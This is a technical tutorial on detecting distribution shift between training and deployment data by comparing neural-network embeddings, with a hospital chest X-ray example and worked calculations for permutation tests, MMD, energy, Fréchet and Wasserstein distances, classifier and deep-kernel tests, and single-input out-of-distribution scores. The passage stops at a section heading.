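# Detecting distribution shift with embedding distances

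## What it means for test data to differ from training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and the distribution of the data it is later given. A model's test score measures its performance on data like the test data, so the score may not hold when the data change. One common way to look for such a change is to run a batch of old inputs and a batch of new inputs through a trained neural network, which computes a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each input. The embedding distance is a measure of how far apart the two sets of embeddings are.

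The method is appealing mainly because it doesn't need correct answers for the new inputs. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that a diagnosis may come days, weeks or months after a medical image is taken, and that paying people to label images in the meantime can be prohibitively expensive.

Suppose one hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a second hospital then starts to use it.

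### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an X-ray and y for its label, pneumonia or no pneumonia. The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y) and the second hospital's data from q(x, y). Distribution shift means that p(x, y) and q(x, y) are not the same. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed this definition after finding that researchers used several names for the same idea and sometimes one name for several ideas. To separate the kinds of shift, split the joint distribution into two factors, which one can do in either of two ways:

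p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of images, p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x | y) is the distribution of images from patients with a given label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The second hospital might have older patients, or a scanner with higher contrast. The correct diagnosis for any given image would stay the same, but the mix of images would be different.

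Label shift is a change in how common the labels are, so q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). In the hospital example, pneumonia is more frequent at the second hospital but looks the same on film. Medical papers often call this prevalence shift. It also changes p(y | x). If pneumonia goes from 10% of patients to 30%, the prior odds go from 1:9 to 3:7. The odds for every image then rise by a factor of 27/7, so an image with a 50% probability of pneumonia at the first hospital has a probability of about 79% at the second. A model that is well calibrated at the first hospital will therefore give probabilities that are too low at the second, even though it ranks sick patients above healthy ones exactly as well as before.

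In pure concept shift, the distribution of images stays the same but the probability of each label given an image changes, so q(x) = p(x) but q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). For example, the second hospital's radiologists might record faint opacities as pneumonia where the first hospital's would have written "normal". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call this annotation shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They think it plausible that health centres in one international project would use slightly different labelling policies or grading scales, or annotators with different amounts of experience.

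The distinction between covariate shift and label shift is less clear in practice than in the equations. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the inputs cause the label, and label shift only where the label causes the inputs. They put most medical diagnosis under label shift, since diseases cause symptoms. But a pneumonia label extracted from a radiologist's report is at least partly an effect of the image, as Castro and colleagues observe about report-based labels in general. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts a new scanner as covariate shift without considering the direction of causation. This looser usage is more practical for monitoring.

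Moving from one hospital to another can change the patients, the prevalence of disease and the labelling method all at once. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's. Human curators labelled the Indiana images from their reports, while two different text-processing programs labelled the other two collections. Some of the gap in prevalence could therefore be concept shift, but we could not tell how much from the images alone.

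### Encoders, embeddings and the two sets

An encoder is a model, or part of a model, that turns an input into a vector called an embedding. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. Many layers reduce the image to 1,024 numbers, and one last layer turns those into 18 scores for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Everything before the last layer is the encoder, and the 1,024 numbers are the embedding.

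The vector is useful because, if training has gone well, images that call for similar answers tend to have embeddings that lie close together, even though the individual numbers may mean nothing to a radiologist. Raw pixels don't have this property, since moving the patient two centimetres to the left changes nearly every value. The encoder doesn't have to be part of the classifier being examined. Roschewitz and colleagues took embeddings from several networks, including some trained on images without any diagnostic labels.

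A shift test needs two samples: a reference set, which represents the data on which someone has already checked the model, and a candidate set, which is the new sample. For chest X-rays, Roschewitz and colleagues compared 2,000 reference images with candidate sets of 100 to 1,000 images. In the running example, the reference set would be images from the first hospital, and the candidate set might be images from the second hospital's first month, though choosing the two sets well takes more care than that.

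### How a two-sample test works

Two samples from the same hospital will never have identical embeddings, so the distance between them is never zero. A distance of 0.3 on its own could be large or trivial. A two-sample test compares it with the distances expected when both samples come from the same distribution.

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution, so p(x) = q(x). It then computes a statistic, a single number that tends to be larger the more the samples differ. The distance between the two average embeddings is one option, but the maximum mean discrepancy and the energy distance are better choices. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

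A permutation test shuffles the embeddings between the two sets to find how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same source. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the reference set is 1, 2, 3, and the candidate set is 7, 8, 9. The two averages are 6 apart. If all six numbers came from the same source, each of the 20 ways to divide them into a reference set and a candidate set of three was equally likely. Only the actual division and the one with the two sets swapped give a gap as large as 6, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

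Realistic samples can be divided in too many ways to list, so one draws some divisions at random. Badea and colleagues computed the statistic on 200 reference images and 200 candidate images. They then pooled the 400 images and, 999 times, reassigned them at random to two groups of 200 and recomputed the statistic. If b is the number of shuffles that matched or exceeded the original value, the p-value is (1 + b)/1000. For example, b = 12 gives a p-value of 0.013, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, when b = 0.

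The person running the test chooses a significance level beforehand, usually 0.05, and reports a shift when the p-value is at or below it. That choice sets the false alarm rate, the probability of reporting a shift when there is none. Badea and colleagues checked their false alarm rate by comparing unaltered images with other unaltered images, 30 times for each of two classifiers. The embedding test gave one false alarm for one classifier and two for the other, close to the average of 1.5 expected at a 5% rate. At that rate, a hospital that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

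Power is the probability that the test reports a shift when there is one, and it depends heavily on sample size. In the six-number example, the p-value could not fall below 0.1, so at a significance level of 0.05 the power was zero, however far apart the two sets were. Kore and colleagues found a similar effect at full scale when they raised the share of male patients in a candidate set step by step. With 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000 it dropped below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A test that reports no shift on a small candidate set is therefore very weak evidence that nothing has changed. With a large enough set, the test will report a shift even when the difference is too small to matter, because the null hypothesis is exact equality.

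The shuffling argument requires the items to be interchangeable. One dataset in Roschewitz and colleagues' study has four mammograms per examination, and they shuffled whole examinations because splitting up images of the same patient produces too many false alarms. The p-value is also easy to misread. A p-value of 0.03 means that shuffled data would look at least this different 3% of the time. The lecture notes *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022) describe the tests as finding the probability that two samples came from the same distribution, which is not quite right, because that probability also depends on how likely a shift was to begin with.

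### Different sets, odd images and wrong answers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from different distributions. People often want to know instead whether a particular input is unusual or whether the model has become less accurate, and they can mistake an answer to one of these three questions for an answer to another.

If pneumonia is three times as common at the second hospital and nothing else differs, a thousand of its X-rays contain about 300 pneumonias where the first hospital's would contain 100. Each image could have come from the first hospital, so an out-of-distribution score, which rates how unusual a single input is, cannot detect the shift. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) make this point about subgroup shifts in general in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*: when the new data are a differently weighted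 portion of the old, no individual image is atypical, and only a comparison of whole sets can reveal the change.

One knee X-ray among a thousand ordinary chest X-rays should get an extreme out-of-distribution score, but it will hardly change the distance between that set and the training data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) state in *Failing Loudly* that their set-level tests cannot determine whether a given sample is in or out of distribution. They note that if the candidate set has only one example, the task becomes anomaly detection, which has its own methods.

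When pneumonia becomes three times as common but looks the same, the classifier correctly identifies the same fraction of patients with pneumonia as before, and the same fraction of patients without it. Its overall accuracy can still change. If those fractions are 80% and 90%, accuracy falls from 89% at the first hospital to 87% at the second. If they are 90% and 80%, accuracy rises from 81% to 83%. If both are 85%, accuracy stays at 85%. Each hospital's images are the same in all three cases, so a hospital could not use any distance between the two sets to determine whether accuracy fell, rose or stayed the same.

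In real data too, the size of a shift is only loosely related to the loss of accuracy. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, spanning the arrival of COVID-19. A test that combined image embeddings with the classifier's outputs detected the change, with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, stayed roughly level throughout. In the three-hospital data of Zech and colleagues, a classifier trained at the NIH had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. Only the Mount Sinai drop was statistically significant, but Indiana had just 39 pneumonia images, so a real drop there could easily have been missed. A separate network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai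 images, but nobody could have predicted the classifier's accuracy from that near-perfect separation alone.

### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal pure concept shift

Suppose that 5% of the X-rays at each hospital show a faint opacity. The first hospital labels these images normal, and the second labels them pneumonia. A classifier that perfectly reproduces the first hospital's labels will be wrong on 5% of the second hospital's images, even though the images have the same distribution at both hospitals.

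If a test looks only at images, how often it reports a shift can depend only on p(x) and q(x). When p(x) = q(x), the test behaves exactly as it would with no shift, so its power against the new labelling policy equals its false alarm rate. More images do not help, and a better encoder does not help either, because an embedding is a function of the image. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the photographs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that, as expected, every label-free measure in its experiments showed a change of exactly zero in every time window under pure concept shift.

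Frequent comparisons may reveal a gradual change even when the first and last samples look alike, provided the inputs shift during the intermediate stages. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes this possibility for data that arrive in a stream. Frequent comparisons would not help if a labelling policy changed suddenly.

Tasche (2023) points out that many joint distributions of inputs and labels share the same distribution of inputs, and that they cannot be told apart using unlabelled data. So even when the second hospital's images have plainly changed, the images alone are not enough to establish whether p(y | x) has changed too. Reading an alarm as "only covariate shift" or "only label shift" therefore requires an assumption, perhaps a sensible one, from outside the data.

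### The case for embedding distances

Hospitals and others measure how far the candidate set's embeddings lie from the reference set's, hoping to treat a large distance as a reason to doubt the model's answers on the candidate set. That inference depends on four premises.

1. Raw inputs are hard to compare. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixel values, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the power of standard kernel-based tests, the family to which the maximum mean discrepancy belongs, decays badly as the number of dimensions grows.

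2. Embeddings keep the differences that matter. An encoder discards most of what is in an image, and many different images can share one embedding. Rabanser and colleagues concede that one could construct a shift that vanishes entirely in the process, though they suspect that this is very unlikely unless somebody is trying to cause it.

3. One can calibrate the distance against a reference set. The permutation test does this for two samples of interchangeable images. Whether the reference set contains the ordinary variation of a working hospital, from winter to summer or from one technician to the next, is a further matter.

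4. The distance bears on performance. This cannot hold without exception. Badea and colleagues altered embeddings only in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores. Their embedding test reported a shift in all six trials, while none of the 18 outputs changed by more than a rounding error.

Even if all four assumptions hold, they only justify treating a large distance as a reason for doubt. A small distance justifies confidence only if p(y | x) has also stayed the same, and checking that requires labels.

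## How the distance between two sets of vectors is measured

*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 ways to compare two sets of vectors. Only a handful are common for embeddings, and the main thing to know about each is which differences it misses.

In the formulas below, a is an embedding from the reference set, b is an embedding from the candidate set, and ‖a − b‖ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them. Three tiny sets of one-dimensional embeddings are enough to tell most of the measures apart:

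X = {−1, 1}

Y = {−2, 2}

Z = {−√2, 0, 0, √2}

Treat each set as a complete distribution in which every listed point is equally likely, so that sampling noise doesn't matter yet.

### Means and covariances

The simplest measure is the distance between the two average embeddings:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the reference and candidate sets. This distance works well when a shift moves most embeddings in the same direction, as a new scanner might, but it misses any change that leaves the average the same. X, Y and Z all have a mean of 0, so the distance between any two of them is 0, even though Y has twice the spread of X.

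The Fréchet distance also compares covariances, which describe how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Its square is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two covariance matrices and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In one dimension this is just (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. X has a standard deviation of 1 and Y has 2, so the Fréchet distance between them is 1.

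Z has a variance of (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1, the same as X. The Fréchet distance between X and Z is therefore 0, although half of Z's points are at 0, where X has none. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, which describe Gaussian distributions completely but not distributions in general.

People who build image generators rely heavily on a version of this distance, computed on embeddings of real and generated images. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports a case where it disagrees with two-sample tests. StyleGAN-XL had a slightly lower Fréchet score than ScoreSDE (6.29 against 6.48), which should mean its images were closer to real ones. But all eight tests in the comparison distinguished StyleGAN-XL's images from real ones more often than they did ScoreSDE's, though for several tests the gap was within the margin of error.

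Covariances are also hard to estimate. The chest X-ray embeddings in the previous section have 1,024 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has 524,800 separate entries. Two hundred images provide only 204,800 numbers to estimate them from.

### Energy distance

The energy distance uses every pair of points instead of a summary. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, give it as

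2 · mean ‖a − b‖ − mean ‖a − a′‖ − mean ‖b − b′‖

where a and a′ are two draws from the reference distribution and b and b′ are two draws from the candidate distribution. If the distributions are the same, then points from different sets are on average exactly as far apart as points from the same set, and the terms cancel. If the distributions differ, points from different sets are further apart than that.

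For X and Y, the four distances from a point in X to a point in Y are 1, 3, 3 and 1, which average 2. Within X, including each point's distance to itself, the distances are 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1. Within Y they are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The energy distance is 2 × 2 − 1 − 2 = 1.

For X and Z, the distances from the point 1 to the four points of Z are √2 + 1, 1, 1 and √2 − 1. The point −1 gives the same four distances, so the average between the sets is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. Of the 16 ordered pairs within Z, eight are √2 apart, two are 2√2 apart and six are 0 apart, which gives an average of 12√2/16, or about 1.061. The average within X is 1, so the energy distance is 2 × 1.2071 − 1 − 1.0607, or about 0.354. The energy distance therefore detects the difference between X and Z, which the Fréchet distance does not.

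Some authors and software packages take the square root, which would turn 0.354 into 0.595. Some leave out the pairs that match a point with itself, because including them makes the estimate too large on average. Without these pairs, the estimate for X and Y would be 4 − 2 − 4 = −2. A negative estimate is normal for tiny samples and only means that they contain no evidence of a difference. A permutation test works with either version because it treats the shuffled data the same way.

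The distances are not squared because squaring them would reduce the formula to twice the squared distance between the means, which is again 0 for X and Y. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that any exponent for the distances above 0 and below 2 gives a usable version, and that exponents other than 1 sometimes make the test more powerful.

If both distributions have a finite mean, the energy distance is zero only when they are equal, so in principle it can detect any difference between them. In practice, large distances dominate the averages, so a change in fine structure, such as the shape of one small cluster, barely affects the result.

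### Maximum mean discrepancy and the width of its kernel

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distances with similarities. A function called a kernel, k, gives the similarity of two points, and the squared MMD is

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

The signs are the reverse of those in the energy distance because k is large when two points are close. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased version for two samples of different sizes, which averages over all pairs except those that match a point with itself.

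Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that the energy distance equals twice the squared MMD for the kernel ½(‖a‖ + ‖b‖ − ‖a − b‖). With that kernel, MMD² for X and Y is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is half the energy distance of 1.

The most common kernel is the Gaussian:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. If σ is far too large, the kernel is close to 1 for every pair of points, so with σ = 100, MMD² for X and Y is only about 0.00000007. If σ is far too small, the kernel is close to 0 for any two distinct points. With σ = 0.01, MMD² for X and Y is 1, but it would also be 1 for any other two pairs of points that all lay well apart, even if both pairs came from the same distribution.

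The usual solution is the median rule, which sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The six distances among the points of X and Y are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so σ = 2.5 and MMD² is about 0.092. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, say that the rule often works well but fails when the scale on which the two distributions differ is not the scale of their overall variation. Suppose the embeddings form nine distant clusters and the shift changes only the shape of each cluster. Most pairs of points lie in different clusters, so the median distance is large, and a kernel that wide blurs the detail inside each cluster.

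### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel has this property at every width, so the power of the test approaches 1 with any fixed width as the samples grow.

This guarantee is weak in practice. The Gaussian kernels with σ = 2.5 and σ = 100 are both characteristic, yet the second gave X and Y an MMD² of 0.00000007. That is above zero, but it would take an enormous sample to distinguish it from chance. More generally, Sutherland and colleagues note that characteristic kernels differ in power at any finite sample size, so one still has to choose among them.

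According to *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025), the smallest MMD that a standard test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√min(m, n), where m and n are the sizes of the two samples. Halving it takes about four times as many images in the smaller set. If a hospital has 50 new images and 10,000 old ones, collecting more old ones will hardly help.

### Wasserstein distance and one dimension at a time

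The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For two sets of n points each, it is

W = min over all one-to-one pairings of (1/n) Σ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖

where aᵢ and bᵢ are partners in the pairing. When the sets have different sizes, points can send fractions of their weight to several partners. To turn X into Y, one moves −1 to −2 and 1 to 2, so W = 1. To turn X into Z, half of the weight at each point of X moves to 0 and the other half moves outwards by √2 − 1, so W is about 0.707.

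The Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it has the same units as the embeddings. In many dimensions, however, sampling noise keeps two samples from the same distribution far apart unless the samples are extremely large, because each point has few close neighbours to pair with. Finding the best pairing also takes much more computation than averaging over pairs, and a permutation test has to repeat it for every shuffle.

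Another approach is to test each dimension on its own. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over t of |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

where F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the fractions of the reference set and of the candidate set at or below t. Between −2 and −1, half of Y lies at or below t but none of X does, so D = 0.5. For X and Z, D is 0.25.

An embedding with 1,024 dimensions requires 1,024 such tests. At a significance level of 0.05, about 51 of them would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a dimension counts as shifted only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the dimensions are related, but it makes each test much stricter. With 200 images in each set, the gap needed for significance rises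 from about 0.14 in a single test to about 0.23 after the correction.

Testing one dimension at a time also misses changes in how dimensions vary together. Suppose the reference embeddings are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the candidate embeddings are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). In each dimension both sets contain one −1 and one 1, so D is zero for both dimensions, but the energy distance between the two sets is about 1.17.

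The table lists the results for the example sets. The rows use different scales, so one cannot compare numbers down a column.

| Measure | X and Y | X and Z | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 0 | Any change that leaves the average in place |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 0 | Any change that leaves means and covariances in place |
| Energy distance | 1 | 0.354 | Fine structure |
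| MMD², Gaussian kernel, median rule | 0.092 | 0.005 | Differences on a scale far from the kernel's width |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 0.707 | Small shifts in many dimensions, because of sampling noise |
| KS gap | 0.5 | 0.25 | Changes in how dimensions vary together |

### Classifier two-sample tests

Instead of choosing a distance, one can train a classifier to tell reference inputs from candidate inputs, using part of each set for training and the rest to measure accuracy. This is called a classifier two-sample test. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance on new data. With 200 held-out images, half from each set, an accuracy of about 57% is enough to report a shift at the 5% level. The network in the previous section that could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones more than 99.9% of the time was, in effect, an example of this test.

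*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows for one classifier test that the false alarm rate stays under control in large samples however badly the classifier performs, while a better classifier gives the test more power. A classifier test therefore misses the differences between the two sets that the classifier failed to learn from the training half.

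Accuracy counts a confident answer and a near-guess the same, so it discards information about the classifier's confidence. Comparing the classifier's average score on the two held-out sets keeps that information.

### Deep kernels

A deep kernel is a kernel that includes a neural network, which one trains to make the test as powerful as possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, used this form for two inputs x and x′:

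k(x, x′) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(x′)) + ε] q(x, x′)

The network φ turns each input into a vector, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those vectors, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Including q makes the kernel characteristic for any φ. Without q, the kernel would not be characteristic if φ gave two different inputs the same vector, because κ depends only on the vectors.

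An ordinary Gaussian kernel assigns the same similarity to any two vectors that are a given distance apart, wherever they lie. A deep kernel can be sensitive to small distances in a dense cluster but not elsewhere, and its sensitivity to each direction can also vary between clusters.

To train the kernel, Liu and colleagues maximised

J = MMD² / (standard deviation of the MMD² estimate)

which, for large samples, is nearly the same as maximising power. Maximising MMD² alone would not work well. Multiplying a kernel by 1,000 multiplies MMD² by 1,000 too, but it increases the noise just as much and leaves the test unchanged.

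Training and testing have to use different data. A flexible network will find accidental differences between any two samples, so on its own training data it would give a large MMD even without a shift. An ordinary permutation test would not correct for this, because the kernel was fitted to the original division, not the shuffled ones. Retraining the network after every shuffle would correct for it, but would require hundreds of training runs. Liu and colleagues instead trained the kernel on one part of each set, fixed it, and ran the permutation test on the other part.

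Classifier tests are a special case of this approach. Liu and colleagues proved that if the kernel equals ¼ when the classifier assigns both inputs to the reference set and 0 otherwise, the MMD is exactly |accuracy − ½|. If the kernel is instead the product of the classifier's scores for the two inputs, the MMD is the difference between the two sets' average scores. A classifier test learns its whole decision rule from the training half of the data and applies it unchanged to the test half. A deep kernel test learns only how to represent the inputs from the training half, and the MMD then also uses the test half to find the best way to separate the two sets.

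The main image experiment compared CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with CIFAR-10.1, a later test set collected to match it. Classifiers are less accurate on the newer set, for reasons that were unclear, and an earlier check resembling a classifier test had found no significant difference between the images. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031. The deep kernel detected a difference in 74% of trials, compared with 53% for a classifier test based on average scores, 45% for one based on accuracy, and 32% for a Gaussian kernel with a trained width.

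Further comparisons on four other datasets suggest that the training objective mattered as much as the kernel. A deep kernel trained to maximize power had an average power of 0.76. The same kernel trained as a classifier had 0.60, less than the 0.66 of the classifier test based on average scores. A flexible kernel also needs enough training data. On a particle-physics dataset with 1,000 samples, the deep kernel had a power of 0.11, compared with 0.13 for the Gaussian kernel with a trained width.

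### Tests since 2020

Newer tests have improved on those results. Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR comparison in 2026 with a different setup. The deep kernel detected the difference 83% of the time, and their own method detected it 99.8% of the time. Their method pairs each reference image with a candidate image and trains a network on blends of the two. The network has to predict the direction from the reference image to the candidate image using a blend that doesn't identify which is which. If both images come from the same distribution, swapping them is equally likely, so the directions cancel on average and the network can't predict them better than chance. If its predictions on held-out pairs beat chance, the distributions differ.

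This method also has to split the data. Two tests from 2023 avoid the split by combining many simple kernels, and in the same comparison they also beat the original deep kernel, with 94% and 86%. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists another way to avoid it, which is to learn the representation from other data. A hospital that takes embeddings from an existing encoder is using such a representation. Since the encoder was not trained on the images under test, the hospital can use all of them for the test. The drawback, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that the test then depends on whether features learned for another task happen to capture the shift.

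Other work improves the kernel tests. *DUAL* (2025) trains several different kernels together, so the test does not depend on a single one. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales the MMD by the size of the average similarities within each set and reports higher power with all four kinds of kernel it tried, including deep ones. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends deep-kernel tests to sets of different sizes and shows that using all available samples gives more power than discarding some to make the sets equal. This is useful for monitoring, where the reference set is usually much larger.

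### Distances for a single input

Sometimes the question is whether one X-ray is unusual, and then there is no second set to compare. Two common out-of-distribution scores measure how far a single embedding h lies from the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance is a distance from the average that takes the spread of the data into account. Its square is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings. In one dimension, it is simply the number of standard deviations between h and the mean. The nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from h to the k closest reference embeddings:

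(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Some versions use only the distance to the k-th neighbour.

The set X shows how the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can disagree. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A new point at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, so it looks typical, but its nearest neighbour is one unit away. A new point at 1 has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, but its nearest-neighbour distance is 0 because it coincides with a reference point. The Mahalanobis distance assumes a single cloud around the mean, so it can miss inputs that fall between clusters. The nearest-neighbour distance works with clustered data, but it gives high scores to ordinary inputs from rare groups, whose neighbours are few and far apart.

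Scores for single inputs can also be combined to test a whole set. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *LOTTERY* for very small candidate sets, where splitting the data would leave very few inputs in each half. They computed several scores, including the two above, using only reference data, and averaged each score over the candidate set. They then mixed the candidate inputs with held-out reference inputs, drew random groups the size of the candidate set from the mixture, and compared the candidate set's result with the results for these groups. On embeddings of CIFAR-10 images, with 100 reference images and four candidate images, their test had a power of 0.97, compared with 0.52 for the MMD with the median rule and 0.21 for a deep kernel.

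An attacker had altered the candidate images in that experiment to fool the same network that supplied the embeddings, so a natural shift might be much harder to detect. The method also needs plenty of reference data. On an artificial dataset with 100 reference points and 50 candidate points, its power was 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the best alternative.

### How AUROC measures a score

Researchers usually judge out-of-distribution scores by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the fraction of unusual inputs that score above a threshold against the fraction of ordinary inputs that do, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random unusual input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half.

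Suppose four ordinary X-rays have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unusual ones have scores of 4, 5 and 7. They form 12 pairs of one unusual and one ordinary X-ray. The unusual one has the higher score in 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC has the advantage of not depending on a threshold, but a hospital has to pick one. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unusual inputs are. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of unusual images and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones, which would usually go with a good AUROC. If 10 images in 10,000 are unusual, the hospital will catch 9 of them, along with 999 false alarms.

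A set-level test can detect a shift even when the AUROC is near 0.5. If the scores in two sets follow normal distributions whose means are 0.2 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is only about 0.56, which is nearly useless for judging a single image. With 1,000 images in each set, a test that compares the average scores would detect the difference more than 99% of the time.

### How scale and direction distort distances

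The Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the dimensions with the largest numbers, whether or not they matter. Suppose an embedding has two independent dimensions with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a new scanner adds 0.5 to the second. A KS test on the second dimension would easily detect this shift of five standard deviations. But the median distance between two embeddings is about 9.5, and nearly all of it comes from the first dimension. With a Gaussian kernel of that width, an extra gap of 0.5 changes the similarity of two embeddings by about 0.1%, so the MMD is tiny.

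Real shifts can be concentrated in a few dimensions too. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) compared 768-dimensional embeddings of clean and corrupted versions of 50,000 photographs, and found the dimension that changed the most for each photograph. When the corruption was a change of contrast, fewer than 20 dimensions accounted for 95% of photographs. For every type of corruption, fewer than 50 dimensions accounted for 80%. How easily a Euclidean distance would detect such a shift depends on how much those dimensions vary among ordinary images.

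Another problem is that embeddings often point in roughly the same direction from zero, which researchers call anisotropy. It mainly affects cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. Subtracting the same vector from every embedding does not change the Euclidean distances between them, so a shared offset does not affect the energy distance or the Gaussian MMD.

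The same kind of subtraction can show how much of a shift is common to all inputs. Murphy and colleagues found that, under heavy noise, the clean and noisy embeddings of the same photograph had an average cosine similarity of −0.44. After they subtracted the average displacement from the noisy embeddings, the average similarity rose to 0.51. Much of the shift was therefore the same for all the photographs, and even the distance between means would detect that part.

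Whitening deals with both scale and direction. It replaces each embedding h with

w = Σ^(−½) (h − μ)

where μ and Σ are again a mean and a covariance matrix. To compute Σ^(−½), one writes Σ as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions in which the embeddings vary independently of one another and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each. Then Σ^(−½) = UΛ^(−½)Uᵀ. The effect is to centre the data and divide by the standard deviation in each of those directions. In the scanner example, the shift of 0.5 becomes a shift of 5, while both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1. The Euclidean length of w is exactly the Mahalanobis distance of h.

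Both sets need to be whitened with the same μ and Σ. Whitening each set with its own would give both a mean of zero and the same covariance, erasing any shift in mean or covariance. For a permutation test, μ and Σ should come from the pooled data or from separate reference images. Estimating them only from the reference images under test would treat the two sets differently in a way that shuffling doesn't reproduce, so the false alarm rate could be wrong.

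With 1,024 dimensions and 200 images, at least 825 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so whitening would require dividing by zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance first. The choice of constant matters because whitening amplifies the directions with the least variance, and many of these may contain little but noise. Whitening helps when the shift lies in a direction that normally varies little, but it can hide a shift in one of the few directions with a large variance, because a thousand others then count just as much.

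## Testing raw inputs compared with testing embeddings

The case for embedding distances starts from the premise that raw inputs are hard to compare. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) gives the usual argument that learned vectors tend to have fewer dimensions and less noise than the raw data, so a test on them should be faster and more accurate. The experiments below suggest that the number of dimensions matters less than which differences between inputs the vectors preserve.

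### How power falls as dimensions are added

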